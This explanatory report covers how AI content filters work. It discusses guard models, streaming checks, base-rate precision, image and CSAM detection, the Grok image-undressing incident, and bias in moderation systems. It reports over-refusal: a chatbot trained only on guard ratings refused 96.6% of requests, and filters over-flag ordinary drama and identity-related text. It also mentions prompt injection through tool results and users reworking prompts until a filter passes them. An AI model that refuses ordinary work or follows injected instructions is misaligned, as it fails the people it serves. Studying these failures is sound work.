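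A model that writes out a long chain of reasoning takes longer still. OpenAI sometimes lets the answer go ahead while Safety Reasoner is still checking it, and intervenes afterwards if necessary. Several teams have tried to shorten the reasoning. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) compresses it into ten internal steps that the model never writes out. The resulting guard reached 84.5% accuracy on tests with custom policies and ran about 11 times faster than a similar-sized model that writes its reasoning in full. It still names the clauses that the content violates, but nobody can read its reasoning.

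A separate guard also needs its own hardware. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model fits on one H100, a powerful data-centre chip, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*. The PGuard paper reports that running a second large model as a guard can raise the cost of serving a chatbot to as much as 2.7 times the original. PGuard avoids most of this added cost by attaching its classifier to the chatbot and reusing values the chatbot already computes. On the largest model tested, with 122 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), this reduced output speed by at most 2.3%. But the developer must train PGuard separately for each chatbot and have access to the chatbot's internal values. A business that rents a model over the internet normally lacks that access.

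### Why a response needs its prompt

Guard models such as Qwen3Guard receive the conversation along with the response, because whether a response is harmful can depend on what came before it. For example, the answer "Yes, wait until she is asleep and then go in through the back door" is harmless if the user is planning a birthday surprise but dangerous if the user is stalking someone.

The prompt and the response need to be judged separately because a harmful request can get a harmless answer. For example, the sample spam policy in OpenAI's user guide has one label for spam and another for requests to produce it. "Write a sales blast message with 10 links" gets only the request label.

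Companies and researchers disagree more about which prompts are harmful than about which responses are. The Qwen3Guard team found that some test sets label borderline prompts safe because the chatbot is expected to answer them safely, while others label them harmful to stop problems early. How safe the lenient approach is depends on how well a company checks the chatbot's answers.

Like OpenAI's moderation service, guard models can flag a refusal because it mentions the harmful subject. Qwen3Guard labels refusals separately, so an application can recognise these cases. On one test, the 4-billion-parameter version found 98.4% of refusals, but about one in six of the responses it labelled as refusals were not refusals. An application that showed every response with this label without further checks would let some harmful answers through.

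Guards can also cause too many refusals if developers use the guards' ratings to train a chatbot. When the Qwen3Guard team rewarded a small chatbot only for answers that the guard rated safe, the chatbot's refusal rate rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. When the team also rewarded helpfulness and penalised refusals, the rate fell to 5.3%, and WildGuard, a guard from another developer, still rated 98.1% of the answers safe.

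### Checking an answer while the model writes it

If a programmer requests OpenAI's moderation scores for an answer that is streamed to users piece by piece, the scores arrive only after the answer is complete. The application can hold back the text until the scores arrive, which makes the user wait, or show it as it is generated and risk having to withdraw it.

A third option is to check the answer repeatedly with an ordinary guard. If the guard rereads everything after every 32 tokens, it runs 20 checks on a 640-token answer and reads 6,720 tokens in total, more than ten times the answer's length. Qwen3Guard's streaming version instead classifies each token as it arrives and reuses its earlier computations, so the work grows roughly in proportion to the answer's length.

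To train the guard, the team needed to know where each harmful answer became harmful. They cut the answers off at different points and had several language models continue them. They marked a point as the start of the harm if at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial and a larger model also classified the text up to that point as unsafe. In use, the guard flags an answer only after flagging two tokens in a row, so that one odd token doesn't stop the answer.

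The streaming version is slightly less accurate. For the 8-billion-parameter model, its average F1 score on English responses was 81.1, compared with 83.9 for the version that reads complete answers. In a separate test, annotators marked the sentence where each of 813 answers first became unsafe or controversial. The guard's first flag fell within that sentence in nearly 86% of cases, but the team had removed answers on which the annotators disagreed, so this result covers relatively clear cases. Reasoning that a chatbot writes before its answer was harder to screen, and the guard caught harmful material within the first 128 tokens in about two-thirds of the samples.

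PGuard detects many harmful answers even earlier. Of the harmful answers it caught, it flagged 86.3% within the first tenth of the text and 92.3% within the first fifth. The prompt may contribute to this early detection, since the chatbot whose internal values PGuard uses has already processed the question. PGuard normally scores the answer every ten tokens, so at most nine more tokens appear before the next check.

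Some versions of PGuard keep a running summary of the text so far, which makes their scores more stable. In about 93% of the answers that one such version flagged, the score stayed high for at least 50 consecutive tokens. For versions that score each position without a summary, the figure was 60–69%.

Streaming guards check an answer as it is being generated, so they can't see what comes next. An answer that begins "Scammers often tell their victims that" may become a warning or a script for a scam. *FreoStream* (2026) gives this as one reason streaming guards block harmless text on sensitive subjects and miss some deliberate attacks. *SentGuard* (2026) proposes waiting for the end of each sentence, which gives the guard more context but may let the user read a harmful sentence before the answer stops.

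*NExT-Guard* (2026) criticises Qwen3Guard's streaming version for reacting too much to individual tokens, and offers a method that needs no additional training. In *PGuard*'s tests, however, NExT-Guard wrongly flagged 58.4% of harmless answers to XSTest prompts, which merely sound dangerous, while Qwen3Guard's streaming version wrongly flagged 0.8%. *PGuard* found no official threshold for NExT-Guard and chose its own, so another threshold might have produced fewer false flags.

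### When harmful responses are rare

Test sets usually contain a much larger share of harmful text than ordinary traffic, so precision looks much better in testing than it would be in use. In the Qwen3Guard team's own Chinese test on political subjects, for instance, 862 of 1,412 prompts were harmful.

If a chatbot writes one million responses and 0.1% of them are harmful, a filter with 90% recall flags 900 of the 1,000 harmful responses. If its false positive rate is 1%, it also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones. Of the 10,890 flagged responses, 900 are harmful, so precision is about 8% and the F1 score is about 15%. On a test set in which half the responses are harmful, the same filter would have an F1 score of 94%.

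A company could hardly ban every flagged user, because that would punish about 11 innocent people for each real offender. It can instead send the 10,890 flagged responses to a slower, more accurate model. Suppose this second check keeps 95% of the true flags and only 5% of the false ones. The last column of the table shows what happens if the company also makes the first filter more sensitive, with 98% recall and a 5% false positive rate.

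| | First filter alone | With second check | More sensitive first filter, with second check |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Responses sent to second check | 0 | 10,890 | 50,930 |
| Harmful responses caught | 900 | 855 | 931 |
| Harmful responses missed | 100 | 145 | 69 |
| Harmless responses flagged | 9,990 | 500 | 2,498 |
| Precision | 8% | 63% | 27% |

If the second check costs 50 times as much as the first, using it on every response would multiply the cost of screening by about 50. Using it only on flagged responses would multiply the cost of the first check alone by about 1.5, or by 3.5 with the more sensitive setting. The more sensitive setting catches 76 more harmful responses but wrongly flags about 2,000 more harmless ones, so the better choice depends on how serious the harm is. A company might accept the extra errors to catch instructions for making weapons, but not to catch mild insults.

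The example probably overstates the benefit of the second check, since harmless text that has fooled one filter is more likely to fool another. Still, a second check helped in tests of PGuard. On a set of ordinary, harmless requests, PGuard flagged 0.215% of the responses, and a reasoning guard that reviewed the flags reduced this to 0.056%. The reasoning guard takes more compute, but it had to read only about one response in 500. On a set of deliberate attacks, the combined score rose from 95.2 to 96.7, entirely through better precision. The reasoning guard could not catch anything PGuard had missed, because it reviewed only flagged responses.

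DoorDash, a US delivery company, screens chat on its platform in a similar way, as Pereira explains in *SafeChat* (2026). It had relied on a large language model alone, which was expensive. Now fast internal models handle the obvious cases, and the language model scores the ones that need more judgement.

Recall also depends on who is writing. A recall of 90% applies to text like that in the test, and people who want to get past a filter can keep changing their approach until something works. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) reviewed 372 studies in *Guardians and Offenders* and found that deliberate circumvention remains a serious problem for commercial models. A high score on a fixed collection of attacks is limited evidence that a method will catch others. In the PGuard team's tests, an older detection method called GradSafe scored 99.5 on one collection and 38.3 on another.

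### Harm that builds up over a conversation

Checking messages separately would miss conversations that become harmful even though each message looks acceptable. For example, a user may ask for parts of a dangerous procedure on different days, or a chatbot may gradually encourage someone's belief that their family is plotting against them.

Guards that receive earlier messages as context can catch some of this. Qwen3Guard receives this context but classifies only the latest message. A policy reader such as gpt-oss-safeguard can classify an entire chat, so an operator could use it to check whether the chatbot has encouraged a delusion at any point. Rereading the chat after every message steeply increases the computation needed, as repeated checks of a streamed answer do. An operator can reduce this by running the full check only at intervals or after a filter that needs less computation flags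 a problem.

There is much less published evidence on long conversations than on single messages. The public test results for gpt-oss-safeguard do not include its accuracy in classifying whole chats. OpenAI's results for its models as chatbots in longer exchanges suggest that a model's own refusals cannot replace a filter. On a standard set of requests about non-violent crime, gpt-oss-120b, the model from which OpenAI made the larger gpt-oss-safeguard, avoided unsafe answers every time. On a harder set that consists mostly of conversations with many turns, it avoided them 69.2% of the time. The second set is also harder in other ways, so length explains only part of the drop.

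A guard that sees only one chat also cannot detect patterns across several conversations or accounts, which companies leave to their investigators.

### Screening what agents do

An agent is a model that can act through tools, for example by sending email or running a program. To use a tool, it writes a tool call, which names the tool and supplies details called arguments, such as an email's recipient and message. The tool returns a result, which the agent reads before deciding on the next step.

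OpenAI's moderation service checks the arguments and results of tool calls when they appear in the conversation. It does not check the tools' names, their descriptions or the schemas that define their inputs, so an application that takes tools from outside suppliers needs another way to check these. Results need checking because a web page or email may contain instructions meant to hijack the agent, an attack known as prompt injection. Meta offers Llama Prompt Guard 2, a small classifier with 86 million parameters, to detect such attacks.

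Content categories can also miss harmful tool calls. An instruction to delete a folder contains no hate, violence or sexual material, yet it may destroy a company's records. Whether it is harmful depends on what the user asked for and what the folder contains. *RePolicy* (2026) therefore studies safeguards that judge a record of an agent's actions against a policy. It treats guards such as Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard as tools for moderating conversations.

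*SafePro* (2026) tested guards on unsafe instructions to agents that do professional work. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model did far better than Qwen3Guard, partly because it had a custom policy that matched the test's definition of unsafe and Qwen3Guard did not. General-purpose models told to act as safety judges were much more accurate than either guard. *SafePro* attributes the guards' weakness to a lack of specialist knowledge. A written policy can supply only part of that knowledge, so a guard that does not understand accounting may miss a fraudulent entry even if the policy forbids fraud.

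## How images are screened

Companies check the prompt, any uploaded picture and the finished image. For video, they also check the frames and the sound. Checking the prompt alone is not enough, because harmless words can produce a harmful image. If a user uploads a photograph of a classmate and types "same photo, but at the beach", whether the result is harmful depends on the photograph and on what the generator draws.

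### The prompt

Companies check image prompts with the same kinds of filters they use for chatbots. Stopping a request at this point saves the computation needed to generate a picture. However, different words can produce the same picture, so a filter may block "a man lying in a pool of blood" and pass "a man asleep in a pool of red paint", although the two images could look almost identical.

A company can make an image generator safer by refusing more requests, but it will also refuse more acceptable ones. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) reports this tradeoff for an older image generator built into a chatbot. When OpenAI let the chatbot refuse requests in addition to using its other safeguards, the share of safe results rose from 95.5% to 97.1%, but the share of acceptable requests that the system fulfilled fell from 94.1% to 85.6%.

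### Uploaded pictures and hash matching

OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) reports that some users uploaded child sexual abuse material to ChatGPT and asked for detailed descriptions of it, or made it part of a sexual role play. OpenAI used hash matching to find known material and a classifier from Thorn, a US child-protection organisation, to find new material. Its specialists looked at an upload only after a classifier had flagged possible abuse. Runway, which makes video generators, describes a similar pair of checks in *Our Approach to Child Safety*.

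An ordinary digital fingerprint changes completely if a single pixel changes, so anyone could defeat it by cropping the picture slightly. Services therefore use perceptual hashes, which stay nearly the same when someone resizes or compresses a file. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* recommends systems including Meta's PDQ to programmers. PDQ shrinks the picture to a small greyscale version, measures the broad patterns of light and dark, and records them as a row of 256 ones and zeros.

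The software compares two pictures by counting the positions at which their 256-bit hashes differ. The hashes of unrelated pictures differ at about 128 positions on average, as two random sequences would. A resized copy usually differs from its original at only a few. A common rule treats 31 or fewer differences as a match.

The software needs a list of hashes to compare against, and some suppliers offer only the software or only the list. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives reports of CSAM in the United States, keeps lists of hashes of confirmed material. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British hotline, offers a matching service for small companies. A match is strong evidence because someone has already examined the original image.

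Hash matching misses newly generated images because nobody has examined them yet. NCMEC keeps a separate list of AI-generated CSAM, which helps when someone uploads a confirmed image again, but a user can generate a different one in seconds. A hash list also can't stop someone from uploading an ordinary family photograph to turn it into an abusive image, because the photograph itself is legal.

### How a classifier scores a picture

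Companies need a classifier to judge a picture that nobody has seen before. A digital picture is a grid of pixels, each stored as three numbers for the amounts of red, green and blue. A neural network converts these into a shorter list of numbers that represent visual features such as shapes, textures and objects. The network learns which features to extract by training on labelled pictures.

The last layer multiplies each feature xᵢ by a learned weight wᵢ and adds the results to a constant b: z = b + Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ. It then converts z into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula p = 1/(1 + e^−z). A z of −2 gives a score of about 0.12, a z of 0 gives 0.5, and a z of 2 gives about 0.88. A classifier that covers several categories can calculate a separate z for each, so a photograph of a racist attack can score highly for both hate and violence.

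Such a classifier looks only at the picture. OpenAI's safety reasoning model can also consider the written policy, which helps when a picture is harmful because of the information it contains. Before releasing ChatGPT Images 2.0, OpenAI asked it for pictures, such as infographics, that might help a beginner make biological toxins. An expert in biological weapons found that a few of the results were accurate enough to help. OpenAI wrote a version of its biological safety policy for images and used 772 pictures to test how well the reasoning model applied it.

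### What each check caught in one system

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) gives separate results for the prompt check and the image check. OpenAI wrote prompts designed to break its rules and generated images from them. A model judge assessed each image ten times, and OpenAI used the consensus to decide which images broke the rules. It then determined which check would have caught each of those images. The test covered the normal "instant" mode and a "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons before generating an image.

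| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---:|---:|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Images that broke the rules | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Caught by the image check | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Caught by the prompt check | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Caught by at least one check | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Missed by both | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |
| Missed, as a share of all images | 0.87% | 0.84% |

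In instant mode, the image check missed 87 violating pictures. The prompt check, which does not examine the picture, caught 60 of them. However, the two checks tend to fail on the same cases. Both missed 27 pictures, compared with about 20 expected if their errors had been independent.

The share of all test images that broke the rules and would have reached the user was almost the same in thinking mode and instant mode. Recall alone makes thinking mode look much less safe, because screening missed 12.5% of violating images in that mode and only 3.9% in instant mode. But OpenAI had trained the thinking model to turn forbidden requests into harmless images, so there were far fewer violating images to catch.

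These figures depend on the judge. If the judge failed to recognise a violation, the picture was not counted, so missing it did not lower either check's recall. OpenAI also does not report how many harmless pictures the checks would have blocked.

In the later Images 2.5 release, failure rates varied by subject. When OpenAI tested the Sunburst model, violating images got through for 0.52% of sexual prompts, 1.13% of self-harm prompts and 2.86% of prompts about violent or non-violent wrongdoing. One likely reason is that nudity is visible in the picture, whereas a forged receipt looks just like a genuine one. The rate for extremism was zero, but the published percentages are consistent with a test of only 39 prompts, in which case one failure would have raised it to 2.6%.

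### Video and sound

For Sora 2, a video generator launched in 2025, OpenAI ran its safety models on the prompt, frames from the finished video, a transcript of the audio and a written description of the scene. It also checked users' comments. According to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely*, automated systems scanned everything in the app's public feed, and human reviewers focused on the most serious harms.

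A ten-second video at 24 frames per second contains 240 images. If a company checks only one frame per second to save computation, a forbidden image that appears for half a second has a 50% chance of appearing in a checked frame. Checking more frames improves recall but creates more opportunities for false alarms. If each of ten frames had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. The real figure would be lower, because neighbouring frames look alike and a classifier tends to make the same decision about them.

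Single frames also lose the order of events. One frame of a man with his arm around another's neck could come from a rescue or an attack. A written description of the whole scene can restore some of this context.

A transcript lets the company apply its text filters to speech, but it omits tone of voice, music and other non-speech sounds. It also does not show whether a generated voice imitates a real person. OpenAI acknowledged that perfect protection is difficult for audio.

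### OpenAI's classifier for child sexual abuse material

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI released an image classifier for CSAM, which is free to organisations it has vetted. OpenAI's general moderation service cannot replace the classifier, because it checks only text for sexual content involving minors. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that NCMEC helped design, train and evaluate the classifier. Through NCMEC, OpenAI could use restricted material from past cases, which developers in most countries could not lawfully collect themselves.

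The classifier gives a score for how likely a picture is to be CSAM and a separate signal for whether it may be AI-generated. OpenAI says that no other widely available classifier has a specific signal for this. Some generated pictures carry a mark of their origin. OpenAI's Images 2.5, for example, adds an invisible watermark and a record in the file. These marks help only with generators that add them, while a classifier can estimate whether any picture is AI-generated.

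Reviewers can use the second signal to decide which pictures to look at first, but a generated picture may still involve a real child. According to Safer by Thorn's *What is AI-Generated CSAM?* (2026), some of this material shows entirely invented children, and some is made by altering innocent photographs of real ones. A reviewer who moved every generated picture to the end of the queue could overlook a child who lives with the offender.

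#### Fewer flags for the same number of abusive images

OpenAI compared the new classifier with its existing tool on images that users had uploaded. OpenAI estimated that the classifier would flag 48% fewer images while finding about as many abusive ones.

If the old tool flagged N images and T of them showed abuse, its precision was T/N. The new classifier flags 0.52N images and catches about as many that show abuse, so its precision is about T/(0.52N), or 1.92 times as high. This agrees with OpenAI's statement that flagged images were about twice as likely to contain abuse.

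Suppose the old tool flagged 1,000 images, of which 300 showed abuse, for a precision of 30%. The new classifier would flag 520 images, including the same number of abusive ones, for a precision of about 58%. Reviewers would see 220 harmless images instead of 700. Even if every image the new classifier flagged were abusive, the old tool's precision could not have been much above 52%, so about 48% or more of its flags were wrong.

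The estimate does not measure how many abusive images both tools missed. AiSeek's *OpenAI image-detection tool cuts human reviews by 48%* (2026) adds that the test used pictures uploaded to ChatGPT and that results may differ elsewhere. As with text filters, the same classifier would have lower precision on a service where CSAM is rarer.

#### The partners' tests

Three companies tested the classifier before its release, and each reported a different kind of result. At fal, which runs image and video models for other businesses, reviewers confirmed that 72% of the high-confidence flags were previously unseen CSAM. This figure measures precision only for the images the classifier was most certain about.

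The video company invideo AI said that one in four flagged cases led to a ban. The other three were not necessarily false alarms, because a company may have other reasons not to ban someone. SafetyKit, which supplies moderation tools, found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualised children. That figure is recall on one type of content and does not measure how many harmless drawings the classifier flagged.

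#### Human review

OpenAI says that a score alone cannot establish that a picture is abusive, and that experts need to review it. To get access to the classifier, an organisation must be able to review flagged material and report it to NCMEC. Many small companies have no system for doing either. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) describes the organisation's own free system, Coop, which now works with the classifier. ROOST was one of OpenAI's partners for the launch.

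Coop puts flagged pictures in a queue for trained reviewers and can send their reports to NCMEC. It can also use hash matching and Google's classifier alongside OpenAI's. An organisation could therefore use hashes to identify known files and run a classifier only on pictures without a match.

#### Lower recall for Black children

OpenAI's (2026) model card for the classifier covers its training, tests and limitations. The most troubling result is that the main detection signal caught about 61.3% of the CSAM images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups in the test, as Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) report in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*.

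The gap looks even larger when measured by missed images. Out of 1,000 abusive images in each group, the classifier would miss about 387 tagged as Black, two and a half to four times as many as in the other groups (97 to 155). If real cases resemble the test set, abuse of Black children is more likely to go undetected. The overall comparison with the old tool doesn't show this, because an average can hold steady or improve while one group does badly.

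A lower threshold would catch some of the missed images, but it would also wrongly flag more acceptable ones. The number caught would depend on how far below the current threshold the missed images scored.

Rodriguez and colleagues nevertheless consider the model card an advance for child safety. They say that organisations need such figures to choose thresholds and plan human review. They also say that other developers of these classifiers have not published any, so nobody can tell whether competing products treat Black children better or worse. They expect similar biases elsewhere, since earlier studies found them in text moderation and image filtering. They want OpenAI to investigate the causes and show an improvement.

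They also criticise the racial categories for following US usage and not measuring physical appearance, and they expect a classifier trained on another collection, such as the British police database of abuse images, to perform differently. One of the five researchers, Camille François, works for ROOST, so the group is not entirely independent of the launch. Their praise for the card therefore calls for some caution, but the connection hardly weakens their criticism of the results.

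ROOST also says that the classifier is weaker on images of the youngest children and that OpenAI has not tested it on video. A service could run it on individual frames but would have to measure the errors itself. OpenAI has called for shared, independent tests of CSAM detection systems, and ROOST has started its own research into their accuracy.

### Why edits of real people are hard to screen

A CSAM classifier detects visible content, but much of the harm in edited photographs of real people depends on who requested the edit and why, which the image doesn't show. Suppose a user uploads a picture of a woman in a winter coat and asks for her to be shown in a swimsuit instead. The original photograph is harmless, and the edited one may look like any holiday picture. The edit is acceptable if the woman requested it herself or models for the shop that sells the swimsuit, but it is abusive if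 a colleague made it to humiliate her.

No classifier can determine from an image whether the person shown consented. Face recognition might identify the person, but it can't establish what they consented to. A company can ask the user to confirm that the person agreed, but a user who plans to abuse the image will say yes.

Age is at least partly visible, but the difficult cases are people close to the legal limit. Software that is typically wrong by three years cannot reliably separate a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old. Lighting, make-up and the editing can also change how old a person looks. A company could refuse sexualised edits of anyone who appears younger than 25, which would protect most teenagers but also block edits of many adults.

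For Images 2.5, OpenAI analyses the photograph and the prompt together to look for malicious edits. This can help when the meaning of a prompt depends on the photograph. For example, "make it shorter" is an ordinary request when the photograph shows a hedge, but may be malicious when it shows a schoolgirl in a skirt. OpenAI can still only infer the user's purpose from the photograph and the prompt.

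A company can avoid having to judge consent by restricting a whole class of edits. According to OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card*, the company initially restricted uploads of pictures of realistic people, along with all video uploads. It also set strict moderation thresholds for content involving minors. Upload restrictions are much easier to enforce than a rule about consent, but they also stop people from editing pictures of themselves.

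### Grok and the undressing of real people

In late December 2025 and early January 2026, users of the social network X discovered that Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, had few restrictions. On request, it would alter photographs of real people to put them in bikinis or otherwise strip them down. Techdirt, a US technology news site, reports that the people in these pictures included children. Because Grok worked inside X, users could create and publish a picture in almost a single step.

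Musk added to the attention by asking Grok to put his own head on a picture of the actor Ben Affleck in a bikini, and answered "perfect" when it did. The edit raised no problem of consent because Musk was its subject, but it publicized that Grok would do the same to others. As criticism grew over the pictures of children, Musk said that people who used Grok to make illegal material would face consequences.

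#### How many pictures

The best-documented estimate of how many sexualised images Grok posted on X comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group. Hetzscholdt describes the method in *Doe v. xAI*, a commentary credited to ChatGPT. Grok posted about 4.62 million images between 29 December and 8 January. CCDH estimated from a random sample of 20,000 that about 3.0 million of them were photorealistic and sexualised, roughly 65% of the total, or an average of 190 a minute.

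CCDH estimated that 23,338 of the images showed people who were probably children. Only about 100 pictures in the sample fit that description, so the 95% interval is wide, from 17,099 to 30,039. Even the lower figure would mean more than 1,500 such images a day.

Both estimates depend on judgements about which pictures were sexualised and which showed people who looked like children, and age is hard to guess from appearance. A posted image also does not show whether its subject agreed to it, so the 3.0 million is not a count of victims. "Sexualised" is a broader term than "illegal", which matters for the lawsuits that followed.

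#### Restrictions and regulators

On 9 January, X limited Grok's image generation and editing on the network to paying subscribers. Fewer people could then make images there, and those who did were easier to identify, but subscribers could still make the same requests as before. On 14 January, X announced that the Grok account would no longer edit photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing, whether or not the user paid. X also said it would block the generation of such images in places where they were illegal.

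The second measure also covered willing subjects, so it removed the need to judge consent. It still required software to recognise real people and classify clothing as revealing or not.

Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok that month. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January under the Online Safety Act. California's attorney general announced an investigation into xAI two days later. On 26 January, the European Commission opened its own under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

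#### The victims' lawsuits

Several people have sued xAI over sexual images that Grok made of them. In one case that Techdirt describes, a woman from Wyoming says her stepfather uploaded a photograph of her at age 11 and used Grok to create more than 7,000 abusive images. The plaintiffs allege he chose Grok because it was less restrictive than other models. They also say xAI reported the matter to NCMEC but sent only the original photograph, and did not respond when the police asked for the generated images and information that could have identified him.

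If that is accurate, xAI had enough information to file a report but left out the evidence of the crime. The original was an ordinary photograph of a girl on a couch, and an investigator could not tell from it what Grok had produced.

On 26 August 2026, another woman filed *Doe v. xAI* in a federal court in California, a proposed class action on behalf of people whose childhood pictures Grok had turned into CSAM. Images of her abuse as a young child have circulated for many years, and child-protection organisations have long had their hashes. She alleges that Grok has generated new abuse images of her. Hash matching would recognise the old files but not the new pictures, although they show the same victim.

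She also claims that xAI relied too heavily on filtering the text of prompts and left Grok able to produce abusive images. Her complaint cites instructions to Grok stating that words such as "teenage" and "girl" do not necessarily refer to a minor. Those words can describe adults, but under such instructions they are useless as a warning unless another check assesses the age of the person in the picture.

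The other claim is that xAI's training data included the known images of her abuse. Hetzscholdt considers this claim less well supported than those about what Grok generated. X's policies allow public posts and conversations with Grok to be used for training, so the data could have included her images, but the policies do not prove that it did. No court had ruled on any of these allegations when Hetzscholdt's commentary appeared on 30 August.

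The plaintiff wants damages, a court order against xAI and the destruction of the illegal material. The main federal law she relies on lets a victim claim either actual damages or a fixed $150,000. If the class is large, the fixed sum alone could cost the company a lot.

#### xAI's position

xAI holds that the users who made the images are responsible. In July 2026, it sued one of them in a federal court in Texas for creating CSAM and sexual images of people without their consent. It argues that the user broke its terms of service, which ban undressing real people and sexualising children. Under the same terms, it wants the user to cover what his victims' lawsuits cost the company.

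In that lawsuit, xAI says it takes violations extremely seriously. By its own count, it had suspended 52,222 accounts and sent 73,604 reports to NCMEC in 2026, which led to at least 244 arrests. Techdirt confirms that police have arrested people for making CSAM with Grok, in some cases after reports from X.

These numbers cover enforcement after the images were generated. They do not include requests Grok refused or violations nobody noticed, so they cannot settle whether its filters were adequate. Mike Masnick, who wrote Techdirt's account, generally believes that users, rather than platforms, should be liable for what users do. He still found it remarkable that a company would sue a user for doing something with its tool that the company had made possible and its owner had promoted.

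## Who is wrongly blocked and what is missed

A filter can have good overall accuracy even when one group of people bears far more than its share of the errors. Suppose a filter checks 10,000 harmless messages, of which 500 mention a minority religion. It wrongly flags 60 of those 500 and 190 of the other 9,500. The overall false positive rate is 2.5%, but the rate is 12% for messages that mention the religion and 2% for the rest. Missed harm can be just as uneven. OpenAI's CSAM classifier, for example, catches far fewer of the abuse images tagged as Black. Testers have to calculate error rates separately for each group to find such gaps.

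### An early framework for comparing groups

In 2023, Hao and colleagues proposed measuring image generators for safety, fairness and "metric equity". Safety is measured by the safe rate, the share of generated images that are not harmful. Fairness covers how the images differ between groups of people. Metric equity means the measure works equally well for every group. For example, if a company judges its product by the share of requests completed, that share should be about the same for prompts about non-Western clothes as for prompts about Western ones.

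The fairness evaluation uses four tests. The first measures the variety of people in the images by entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of images that show group i. Entropy is zero if every image shows the same group and highest if all groups appear equally often. The second compares prompts that name a group with prompts that leave it open, to see whether the system fails more often on one kind. The third, for counterfactual fairness, changes one detail, such as "male doctor" to "female doctor", and checks that the rate of harmful images stays within a set margin. The fourth checks for stereotypes.

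Hao and colleagues tried the framework on 40,904 images, four for each of 10,226 prompts. More than half of the prompts were attempts to produce harmful content. Software scored the images for sexual content and labelled the apparent gender of the people in them. The team then worked out what would happen if a filter blocked the 5% of images with the highest scores for sexual content.

| Prompts | Feminine-looking people blocked | Masculine-looking people blocked |
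|---|---:|---:|
| Gender not specified | 4.8% | 3.1% |
| Gender specified | 3.6% | 3.7% |
| Matched pairs, such as "male doctor" and "female doctor" | 1.2% | 2.4% |

When users did not specify a gender, the filter blocked images of women about one and a half times as often as images of men, although its rule did not mention gender. This does not prove that the filter made more mistakes about women, because nobody checked which of the blocked images were really explicit. The generator may have drawn women in a more sexual way. The filter always blocked the 5% of images that scored highest, even if they were harmless. Because the generator produced little that the software scored as explicit, the cut-off was only about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1.

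The images also followed stereotypes. Sexual prompts produced more women and violent prompts more men, so adding women to every kind of image would not have corrected the imbalance. Head coverings were much more common in faces from Arab countries than in others. The team did not test metric equity, which it considered a matter for finished products.

Hao and colleagues judged the matched pairs fair because the two rates differed by only about one percentage point, but the rate for men was twice the rate for women. How large a gap looks can therefore depend on whether the tester subtracts the rates or divides them.

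### Television plots and identity

In *Auditing GPT's Content Moderation Guardrails*, Mahomed, Crawford and colleagues (2024) ran OpenAI's moderation service on 81 real scripts from well-known US television shows, and it flagged 69% of them. It flagged half of the scripts rated TV-PG, a rating that suggests parental guidance, and 71% of those rated TV-14, although OpenAI required its users to be at least 13. It flagged a smaller share of the scripts that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote from plot summaries, 18.6% and 17.2% respectively.

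Many of these flags were probably correct by OpenAI's definition, which counts any depiction of violence. But a business that blocked everything the service flagged would have lost most ordinary drama. At the time, ChatGPT either showed a warning for such text or hid it.

In a follow-up study, *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2024) examined whose stories the filters flag most. They ran five moderation systems on more than 540,000 online comments and other short texts, and on about 24,000 longer texts, mostly film and television episode plots. For the plots, they used age ratings as the standard and counted a flag as a mistake if the plot was rated suitable for teenagers. They divided each group's false positive rate by the overall rate, so 1 means equal treatment and 2 means wrongful flags at twice the overall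 rate.

All five systems wrongly flagged text about at least one group more often than average, often by a factor of two or three. Every system did this to text about non-Christian religions. Among the longer texts, the worst result was for those about men, which OpenAI's service wrongly flagged at about five times its overall rate. Anthropic's Claude, which the team had instructed to act as a moderator, wrongly flagged about a quarter of the harmless texts about men. Shootings and fights were the most common content in a sample of wrongly flagged plots, so films about men may have been flagged more for their violence than for their subject.

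The reasons for the flags often matched stereotypes. The systems tended to flag text about disability for self-harm, text about sexual orientation for sexual content, and text about non-Christian religions for hate. Proebsting and colleagues also used short phrases that differed only in the group they named, to separate the effect of the words from that of the plots. OpenAI had trained its filter on similar phrases, and the filter wrongly flagged almost none of the phrases about seven of the nine groups. But its rate of wrongful flags for phrases about gay, lesbian, bisexual and transgender people was still 3.6 times the average.

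### Slurs that a group has reclaimed

Some groups use slurs aimed at them as terms of pride or friendship. The same words can also be insults, so a filter has to work out the meaning from the rest of the post. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight language models and moderation systems, along with an older comment filter called Perspective, on 300 posts that each contained one of three slurs. At least five members of the community the slur targets had labelled each post.

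The systems agreed with these raters little more than chance would predict. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, scores ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. They were lowest for the slur against Black people, where nearly every system scored below zero. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a system that labeled every post as reclaimed would have done better than most of the systems tested. WildGuard, a guard model, flagged all of the reclaimed uses and nearly all of the hateful ones.

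The test was hard because raters had to assume that the author belonged to the group, which a filter cannot tell from a post alone. WildGuard's developers also built it to check requests to chatbots rather than posts. Although the study is recent, it tested older models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, so newer ones may do better.

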